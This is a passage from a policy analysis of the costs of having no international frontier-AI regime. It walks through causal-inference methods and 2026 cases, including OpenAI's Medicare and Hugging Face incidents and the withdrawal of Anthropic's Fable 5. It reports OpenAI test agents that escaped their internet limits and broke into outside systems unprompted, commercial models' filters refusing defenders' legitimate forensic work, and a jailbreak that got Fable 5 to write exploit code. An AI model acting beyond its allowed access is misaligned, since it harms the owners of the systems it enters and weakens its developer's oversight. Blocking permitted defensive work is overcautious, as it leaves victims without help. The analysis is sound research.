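Three incidents from 2025 described by Stanford HAI show how a coder might separate the missing regime from other causes. In one, scammers used deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him. In another, scammers cloned the website of the bankrupt American retailer Joann Fabrics. Nobody has publicly identified the tools used in either case, and fraud was already illegal, so a coder could not attribute either loss to the lack of a frontier regime. In the third, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages on X, which has users worldwide, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. Independent testing of updates might well have caught the problem, but xAI's own testing could have too, and the coder would need to record both possibilities.

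Many entries are incomplete. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered, which is often too little to establish a cause. Mandatory reports would contain more, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules in the EU, California and New York do not require authorities to publish them.

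Mengesha and colleagues also propose a standard form of question that requires an analyst to define both the harm and the exposure: among certain subjects in a certain situation, how many harmful events occur per period? For the duty to warn, the question might be: of the incidents each year in which a frontier developer's agent enters a computer system abroad, in how many does the system's owner learn of it only after 72 hours? Answering that would take perhaps a few dozen well-documented cases, and the several hundred other entries in the database would be irrelevant.

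### Rival causes

Even a well-coded incident usually has several causes. Five of them are easy to mistake for the lack of a regime.

| Other cause | How it can pass for a cost of having no regime | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | More capable models can do more damage, and they arrive faster than governments can negotiate | Comparing incidents that involve models of similar capability |
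| Company negligence | A developer skips a precaution it had promised or could easily have taken | Whether rivals under the same rules took the precaution |
| Weak national law | One country's law would have been enough, but it did not exist or nobody enforced it | Whether a country with a stricter law avoided the harm |
| Poor security at the victim | An ordinary attacker could have got in the same way | Whether conventional attacks had used the same weakness |
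| Geopolitical rivalry | Rival governments refuse joint rules and also press their developers to hurry | Whether the harm is just as common where governments are on good terms |

AI capabilities grew a great deal while incidents were rising. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents solved 15% of cybersecurity test problems in 2024 and 93% by early 2026. Such a change would probably have led to more AI-assisted hacking whatever governments had agreed.

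A confounder has to affect both whether rules exist and how much harm occurs. Negligence and poor security mostly affect the harm, so they are better described as competing explanations. Rivalry is a true confounder, and it can make a useless regime look effective. Suppose there are 100 dangerous technologies. States compete intensely over 50 of them, and each of these has an 8% chance of a serious accident each year, compared with 2% for each of the other 50. Suppose also that regimes make no difference to accidents, but that states manage to build them for only 5 of the contested technologies and for 35 of the others. The 40 technologies with a regime then have an average risk of 2.75%, and the 60 without one have an average risk of 6.5%. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that regimes cut the risk by more than half.

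### The attributable fraction

That conclusion would rest on a formula from epidemiology, in which p₀ and p₁ are again the probabilities of harm without and with the regime:

attributable fraction = 1 − p₁/p₀

If a regime really would lower the yearly chance of a serious cross-border incident from 8% to 6%, the fraction is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. Provided the regime causes no such incidents itself, it would have prevented a quarter of those that happen without it, although nobody could tell which. In the example of the 100 technologies, putting the two averages into the formula gives 58%, when the true figure is zero. The result is wrong because the technologies without a regime would not have averaged 2.75% with one.

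The fraction also leaves out the size of the risk. It is 25% whether a regime lowers the chance of an incident from 8% to 6% or from 0.8% to 0.6%, but the second regime prevents a tenth as many incidents. The formula for expected loss therefore uses the difference between p₀ and p₁, not their ratio.

Attributable fractions for different causes need not add up to 100%. Suppose an AI agent can damage an outside company only if the developer's test environment fails, which has a 10% chance each year, and the company's own defences also fail, which has a 20% chance. If the two failures are independent, the yearly risk is 2%. Inspections that made the test environment completely secure would eliminate that risk, and so would perfect defences at the company, so each failure has an attributable fraction of 100%. A regime might therefore have prevented the harm even if the victim had poor security,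 and governments should compare what the two remedies cost.

Climate scientists use the same formula to work out how much greenhouse gases raised the chance of a particular heatwave. They can run a physical climate model many times with the extra gases and many times without. Researchers on frontier AI have no comparable model for p₁ and must estimate it in other ways.

### What each research design would need

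Most study designs compare a group covered by a rule with a group that is not. This comparison is impossible for a truly worldwide regime, because no country is under one today and none would be outside it if it came into force. Partial regimes offer some variation, because the EU, California and, from 2027, New York require frontier developers to report certain incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no such duty anywhere else.

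A before-and-after comparison needs a rule with a clear starting date and an outcome that would otherwise have continued on its existing trend. Abraham and colleagues compared reported deepfake incidents in the three months before and after each of 22 events, from state laws to the Bletchley declaration, adjusting for media attention and the spread of deepfake software. They found no statistically detectable difference after the declaration or after the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A policy change by TikTok in August 2020 coincided with a large fall in reported incidents.

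This is weak evidence that international agreements fail and company rules work. The Bletchley declaration didn't require anyone to act on deepfakes, and the first prohibitions in the EU's act applied only six months after it entered into force, so neither had much chance to change anything within three months. The TikTok result is also fragile. Elsewhere in their analysis, Abraham and colleagues date the start of a low period to July 2020, a month before the policy changed, and label part of that period as a possible effect of the pandemic. The AIID was then recording about one deepfake incident every three or four months. Abraham and colleagues describe the results as associations in time, not effects.

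Difference-in-differences removes shared trends by comparing the change in a place with the rule to the change in a place without it. Suppose the harm rate in the EU falls from 10 to 8 per million users after the EU adopts a testing rule, while the rate in Japan falls from 10 to 9 for unrelated reasons. The estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 1. This estimate is valid only if the two rates would have followed parallel paths without the rule and the EU's rule has no effect in Japan. The second condition is likely to fail for frontier AI, because developers tend to sell much the same model everywhere. If Japanese users also get the safer model, both rates may fall to 8, and the method would find no effect even though the rule reduced harm in both places.

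Analysts can use synthetic control when no single country makes a good comparison. They might compare the EU with an average of Britain, Japan, Canada and other countries, weighted so that the average closely tracked the EU before the rule. Any later gap between the two is the rule's estimated effect. The method needs a long and reliable record for each country, but Stanford HAI describes the AIID's coverage as skewed towards English-language media. Another problem is that the countries in the average would also receive the models that the EU's rule had changed.

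In a natural experiment, who is subject to a rule depends on something unrelated to the harm being studied. The training threshold in the EU's AI Act could provide one. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so developers have duties for models just above the threshold that they don't have for models just below it. But developers know the threshold and can choose whether to exceed it, few models are close to it, and the most capable models are far above it.

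Single incidents may offer a better comparison. When an incident affects both EU and non-EU countries, a developer may have a legal duty to tell the European Commission but none to tell, say, the government of Brazil. Comparing how long the developer took to notify each would hold constant the developer, the model and the failure. The difference would measure fairly directly how much a duty to report speeds up notification, though a developer might also warn one government sooner because it has closer contacts there. Someone would have to publish both dates, and the comparison would miss incidents that begin in developers' own tests, which the act largely exempts.

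Process tracing looks for evidence within a single case, so it needs no comparison group. The analyst lists what else must be true if the causal claim is true, then looks for evidence of it. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, named two of the standard tests in the 1990s. Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing does not prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a claim, but failing barely weakens it. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it in September. The claim that a duty to warn would have helped Australia passes a hoop test only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. A smoking gun would be an internal message in which staff decided to wait because no rule required them to tell anyone. Such messages usually stay inside the company unless a court or regulator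 demands them, and a clear result in one case would not show how common the problem is.

Structural models replace the missing comparison with equations. The modeller specifies how developers choose their safety effort, how a rule would change that choice and how effort affects harm, then runs the model with and without the rule. Helm and Sprinz could do something like this for sulphur because governments had measured emissions for years. For frontier AI, nobody has good data on how much harm an extra week of testing prevents. The modeller has to assume a figure, and a larger one will produce a higher estimate of the harm caused by lacking a regime.

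Forecasters can instead estimate the probability of harm if governments reach an agreement and if they do not. Even accurate forecasts of this kind can overstate the benefit of a regime. For the 100 technologies, a perfectly informed forecaster would answer 2.75% with a regime and 6.5% without one, because a regime is also a sign that rivalry is low. Forecasts can also understate the benefit if governments tend to agree only after a frightening accident. It is better to ask forecasters what would happen if a chance political event, such as one close vote, decided whether the agreement passed. Even then, they may disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%. Months of debate, with prizes for good arguments, did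 little to close the gap.

### States often sign what they would have done anyway

Another drawback of partial regimes as evidence is that states choose whether to join them. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, is the classic statement of the problem. The good news in the title was that states seemed to keep most of their treaty promises even though treaties rarely punish violations. From this, Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and others had inferred that enforcement matters little and that most violations come from unclear terms or a lack of capacity.

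Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the high compliance rates but explained them differently. States help write the treaties they sign, and they prefer ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and his coauthors defined a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. States comply very well with a shallow treaty even without enforcement, but it changes almost nothing about what they do. In a deeper treaty, each state has more to gain by cheating, so the members need a stronger threat of punishment to prevent it.

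The Helsinki Protocol on sulphur fits this account fairly well. It required a smaller cut than the experts in Helm and Sprinz's study expected without a treaty. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova re-examined the protocol in 2005 with statistical methods that account for which countries chose to ratify. Ratifying countries had cut their emissions substantially, but they found no discernible effect of the protocol itself, whereas Helm and Sprinz had given it a score of 0.39. A precise figure for frontier AI deserves little trust when two reasonable methods disagree this much about a treaty with years of emissions data.

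The case for treaties is stronger in a debate about the International Monetary Fund. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted Article VIII of the fund's agreement, a promise not to restrict payments for trade, were less likely to impose such restrictions later. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the fund had encouraged countries to accept only when they were ready to comply, and that most of the effect disappeared once she modelled this choice. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched countries that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and still found a substantial effect. Matching can only account for measured reasons for joining, so the main question is whether unmeasured ones, such as a government's determination to reform, were important. Studies of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty face the same difficulty.

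Existing AI commitments are very prone to this selection effect. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own danger level, so every company could comply fully without changing anything. The six states named as signatories of the Paris Call include neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are. If those six later have fewer incidents than other countries, it may be because they were already cautious. Selection can also hide a real benefit if the countries that join already have the worst problems.

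### Rules for a usable counterfactual

Without a comparison group, a researcher has to reason about what would have happened under different conditions. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), James Fearon argued that anyone who explains a single event already does this, since "A caused B" implies that B would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without A. Fearon wanted researchers to state the imagined case openly and defend it with known historical facts and established regularities that are independent of the claim being tested. For example, a claim about AI developers could be supported by evidence that companies in other industries report accidents sooner when the law requires it, but not by the belief that AI regimes work.

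The imagined change must also be compatible with everything else assumed to stay the same, a condition philosophers call cotenability. A claim that a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing in 2025 would have prevented an incident in 2026 has difficulty meeting this condition. Both governments would probably have signed only if their rivalry had been much milder. The counterfactual therefore changes a confounder, the rivalry, along with the regime, and milder rivalry might have prevented the incident by itself.

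In later work Fearon added that such arguments are credible only when the cause is close in time and place to its effect, because every extra step can go wrong. An argument with four steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only a 41% chance of holding. To claim that a legal duty would have led OpenAI to warn Australia in June, one must show that OpenAI knew and would have obeyed. To claim that the warning would have reduced the damage, one must also show that Australian officials could have done something useful with the extra weeks.

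## Late warnings across borders: the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI knew by 12 August what its agent had done, and it first wrote to the Australian government on 10 September. It could not have warned Australia in June because it did not yet know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this sequence, in Australian time, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

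### From the breach to the prime minister's office

Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, had an old website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally was trying to answer a question about medical spending. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent broke in and retrieved files that were not public. Nobody had told it to do this, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time.

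After other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed a Services Australia mailbox intended for security tips from the public. The team described the weakness, said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and offered a briefing.

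Services Australia staff checked the mailbox once a day and found the message on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing whether the weakness was real on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

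| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's first known record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI's record to its email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The notification lag, from the breach to the email, was 83 days, and the prime minister's office waited 92. The often-quoted figure of 84 days, used in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach. (An Associated Press story, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the breach to 18 July, apparently in error.) The split between the first two stages is less certain than the total, because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but may have known earlier. It therefore took at most 54 days to learn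 of the breach and then at least 29 to send the email.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

If a rule had given OpenAI five days from 12 August to tell Australia, the warning would have arrived by 17 August, 24 days sooner, which is about a quarter of the 92 days. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. If the rule had also named a government contact point staffed day and night, it might have saved most of the last nine days. Together, the two measures would have removed at most 33 days, a little over a third of the total.

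Deadlines of this kind already exist. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, New York will allow 72 hours.

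| Rule | Time allowed | Latest notice, counting from 12 August | Days saved if Australia had been the recipient | Actual recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York law (from 2027) | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 17 August | 24 | European Commission |
| California law | 15 days | 27 August | 14 | State emergency services office |

The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified under the European rules. The agent ran on an internal model in a test, so the AI Act's exemption for research and testing probably covers it. Even without that exemption, OpenAI could have argued that reading aggregate statistics and file names was not a "serious" breach.

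California's definition excludes the breach more clearly. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agent got around Services Australia's controls rather than its developer's.

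Neither rule obliges anyone to tell an affected government elsewhere, so even a breach that qualified under both would not have led to a warning for Australia. Stricter enforcement in Europe or California would not change that, but an international duty to warn could. Its threshold would need to be low enough to cover intrusions that do little damage, and it would have to apply to internal tests.

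When a reporting deadline starts also matters. OpenAI attributed the August-to-September gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If a deadline ran from the end of the company's investigation, OpenAI might have met it on 10 September without doing anything differently. Under the EU code, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The first report can be brief, with updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.

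### Other explanations for the delay

The lack of a legal duty and OpenAI's own procedures are both possible reasons for the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff who find a security flaw in someone else's software generally report it through whatever channel the owner provides. That is sensible for a flaw that a researcher has come across, but OpenAI's agent had already used this flaw to enter a government system. The policy also allowed staff to choose another route, such as calling the Australian embassy. Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

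In early September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six reports of misbehaviour. They did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

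The framework sorts incidents into three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, although they include many that affect outsiders, for whom a deadline would matter most. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). There are good reasons to delay publication while a victim repairs its systems, but they don't apply to warning the victim privately.

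Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This suggests that the problem is common to the industry, which makes missing rules a more plausible explanation than if only OpenAI had been slow. It is unclear, though, how much of each delay came before the company knew about the incident. OpenAI complained that there was no industry-wide standard for what developers should disclose. It is also working on a proposed way to report safety and security incidents to the US government.

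Neither OpenAI nor the lack of an international rule caused the nine-day delay inside the Australian government. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that the agency could have managed the mailbox better, though it also receives hoaxes. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days later. Australia could have shortened the delay on its own by checking the mailbox more often and passing serious reports upwards at once.

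The Australian government could also have detected the intrusion in June, which would have made a warning from OpenAI almost unnecessary. Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed it. Better monitoring might have removed far more of the delay than a reporting deadline, since most of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. It would also have helped against attackers who don't intend to report themselves. But every government and company with a website would need such monitoring, whereas a duty to warn would apply to a few developers.

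Australian law might also have been enough. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Australia has such a law, and its investigators are considering whether anyone broke it. But to prove unauthorised access, prosecutors normally have to show that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is difficult if an agent acted without instructions. The threat of prosecution might also discourage a company from coming forward, unless the law treated prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

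A new national law could impose the reporting duty directly. Before the breach became public, Albanese had announced in Sydney that parliament would pass national AI laws early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*). iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the government is also considering powers to make organisations disclose quickly when they lose government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. Those powers would not have covered this breach, because the agent took no identifiers, but a broader version could have.

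OpenAI has customers in Australia, so it would have had a strong reason to obey an Australian five-day rule. Such a rule could have brought the warning forward by 24 days, as much as an international one. The delay therefore shows the harm of having no duty to warn, and only part of that harm comes from lacking an international duty. An international rule would help most when a country's market is too small to influence a developer, or when a developer does no business in the country its agents enter.

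### What the breach cost

The direct damage was small. The portal contained no medical histories, individual claims or bank details. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's models had visited three other Australian health and crime-statistics sites, but Marles said this appeared to have been normal use of public information. He also said the information the agent obtained from Medicare had since become public.

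Ordinary hackers have done far more harm in Australia. They stole the health and personal information of around 12.9 million people from the prescription service MediSecure, and the scale of the breach eventually forced the company into administration. An attack on the health insurer Medibank in 2022 exposed the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers.

The response probably cost more than the breach. The government closed the portal, moved its data to a more secure system and set up a taskforce drawing on at least six bodies. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, assisted a separate forensic investigation. Nobody has published a total cost. If 30 people each worked on the response for three months at $200,000 a year, their time would have cost $1.5 million. The government would have had to do most of this work even after a prompt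 warning, because an AI agent had entered its systems for the first time and it would still have wanted to know how.

The 24-day delay therefore seems to have done Australia very little harm. An earlier warning would have let officials close the portal before someone else found the same weakness, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. The delay also damaged trust between the government and OpenAI, a harm that is hard to quantify. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

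### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, discovered the intrusion into its systems before the developer did. The company is based in New York, so the incident was mostly domestic, but it is a useful comparison because the same developer was involved a few weeks later.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems to Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion early the following week. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. By then the company had informed law enforcement, closed the weakness and rebuilt the affected machines, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

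OpenAI also did not know at first that its test agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Two days later, a security alert led its staff to investigate some of its test agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had come across some of the same accounts and addresses. According to OpenAI's technical report, this overlap led the two companies to realise that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

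OpenAI therefore contacted the victim on the day it found the connection, without a deadline requiring it to. Nine days had passed since the first entry, but OpenAI had not known until then, so a five-day rule would not have made the warning any earlier. It is more plausible that the EU code applied here than in the Medicare case, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a commercial product. Even if it did, it would have changed little, because its deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have been 25 July, four days after OpenAI went public.

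The Hugging Face case shows that OpenAI could warn an outsider within a day, but not that it would normally do so when a case was less urgent. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems, so senior staff had strong reason to act at once. The Australian Medicare breach, by contrast, was an old event that turned up among billions of records. A legal deadline would be most likely to change behaviour in less urgent cases like this one.

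OpenAI's message was still useful after the intrusion had ended because it identified the source. For four days after its announcement, Hugging Face had to consider that a criminal group or a foreign state might be behind the attack. That uncertainty could have been much more dangerous if the victim had been, say, a Chinese power company, and the new US-China incident channel would have to handle such cases. A shared duty to search for stray agents and claim responsibility for them might help more in those cases than a duty to report them by a deadline.

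Hugging Face also ran into a problem that better coordination might solve. Its staff wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own computers. This let them finish the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. A company without the equipment or expertise to do this would have lost time. Developers could agree, without a treaty, on a way to give verified victims emergency access.

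### Warnings without a treaty

Software security already has an informal international practice, called coordinated disclosure, for sharing dangerous information. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before publishing details. No treaty or agency backs the practice, but researchers and companies in many countries expect one another to follow it. By Krasner's definition, that shared expectation makes it closer to a regime than many of the AI declarations governments have signed.

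In October 2026, security researchers who used OpenAI and Google models in their audits found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. They reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

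The practice worked in that fixes reached the public before any known large-scale harm. How much credit it deserves is unclear, because attackers may have been slow or website owners quick to install the fixes. The case weakens the claim that warnings cannot cross borders without a formal regime. But warning was easier in the PHP case than in the Medicare case, because the maintainers were the obvious people to tell and expected such reports, and the researchers had nothing to hide. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to report its own agent's misconduct to a government that might then prosecute the company.

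The leak also shows a risk of telling more people. If each recipient of a secret warning has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 63% with a hundred. A regime that told all its member governments about every unrepaired weakness would be dangerous, particularly because some of those governments run hacking operations. It would be safer to tell the affected party at once, and to tell everyone else after the repair, without the technical details.

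### When an earlier warning is worth having

In the Medicare case, a five-day reporting rule could have brought the warning 24 days sooner, but it would have prevented little or no damage. The Hugging Face incident did more damage, but a reporting deadline would not have brought that warning any sooner. If these two incidents were typical, the gross cost of lacking a duty to warn would be close to zero. The 24 days would have mattered a great deal if the agent had still been inside the Medicare system, or if it had taken credentials that criminals could use.

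Even a strict reporting deadline can be too slow to help the original victim. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from a single Hugging Face machine to control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The EU code's shortest limit, two days, is almost four times as long, and it starts only once the developer knows of the incident. For fast-moving incidents, a report mainly helps the next potential victim. OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, uncovered the Medicare breach, which Australia might otherwise never have discovered.

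We cannot estimate p₀, the probability of a catastrophe without a regime, from the incidents of 2026, because nobody knows how many similar intrusions there have been or what fraction of the minor ones could have become major. In both cases, the agents were looking for answers to test questions, and the harm depended largely on what they happened to find along the way. Neither the small losses nor OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face intrusion as a "warning shot" shows whether p₀ is low or high.

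If reporting can prevent a catastrophe, it will probably do so through reports of near misses. Around 26 May, 46 days before the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems, an OpenAI team noticed that test agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the finding was. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Neither the EU code nor California's law clearly requires a report when agents escape their limits in a test but no outsider has yet been harmed. A near-miss rule could have put the May finding in front of an outside expert some six weeks before the intrusion. It would have helped only if the OpenAI team had recognised the finding as reportable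 and the expert had been able to get the tests stopped.

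## National restrictions and incompatible rules

A government that acts alone on a possible danger can harm people in other countries, even if it learned of the danger quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. A sudden loss of access like this is a different kind of harm from the steady expense of complying with many countries' rules, though people blame both on the lack of common rules.

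### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

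The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

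Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department's own regulations let it require a licence when an item might go to military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither had been applied to the use of a model before. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as not being an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive its answers but not its weights or source code. Commerce could have replied that a foreign laboratory with enough of those answers can train its own model on them.

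No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the US on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

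Commerce let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved US organisations when Fable 5 returned, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The usual figure of 18 days therefore understates the wait for any foreign organisation that wanted Mythos 5 to defend its systems. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

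### What the interruption did to users and to Anthropic

The best measurement comes from Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, which used the withdrawal as a natural experiment. Hua tracked the share of developers' proposed code changes on GitHub that projects accepted within seven days, comparing 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable.

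Most of the Fable users switched to Opus 4.8 immediately. Their acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may well have been zero. They also opened slightly more proposals per day during the suspension than before Fable's release.

This shows only that the interruption did little to slow ordinary programming. More than nine in ten changes were already succeeding before Fable existed, and in a sample that Hua checked, authors had accepted their own changes in 95% of cases. A stronger model might have saved them time or handled harder problems without changing the success rate. Three days is also too short for a business to reorganise around a model. A withdrawal after a year of use could be far more disruptive, especially for companies whose sales platforms or coding tools automatically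 send requests to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned of the risk to such companies.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, suggests a modest commercial loss. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculates that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, and attributes the drop to the ban. But GLM-5.2, a cheap Chinese rival, came out between those two weeks. Anthropic's weekly traffic also rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words) before Fable's release to about 5.6 trillion at the end of June.

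Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its median forecast of revenue for May 2027 unchanged, but lowered its estimate of the chance of Anthropic going public before late that month from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic went public in November 2026. The lasting cost may be knowing that a similar order could come again, a risk that Anthropic listed in its prospectus, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

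### A range for the loss

The loss to users can be written as:

loss = users × days × value per user per day × (1 − share that substitutes recover)

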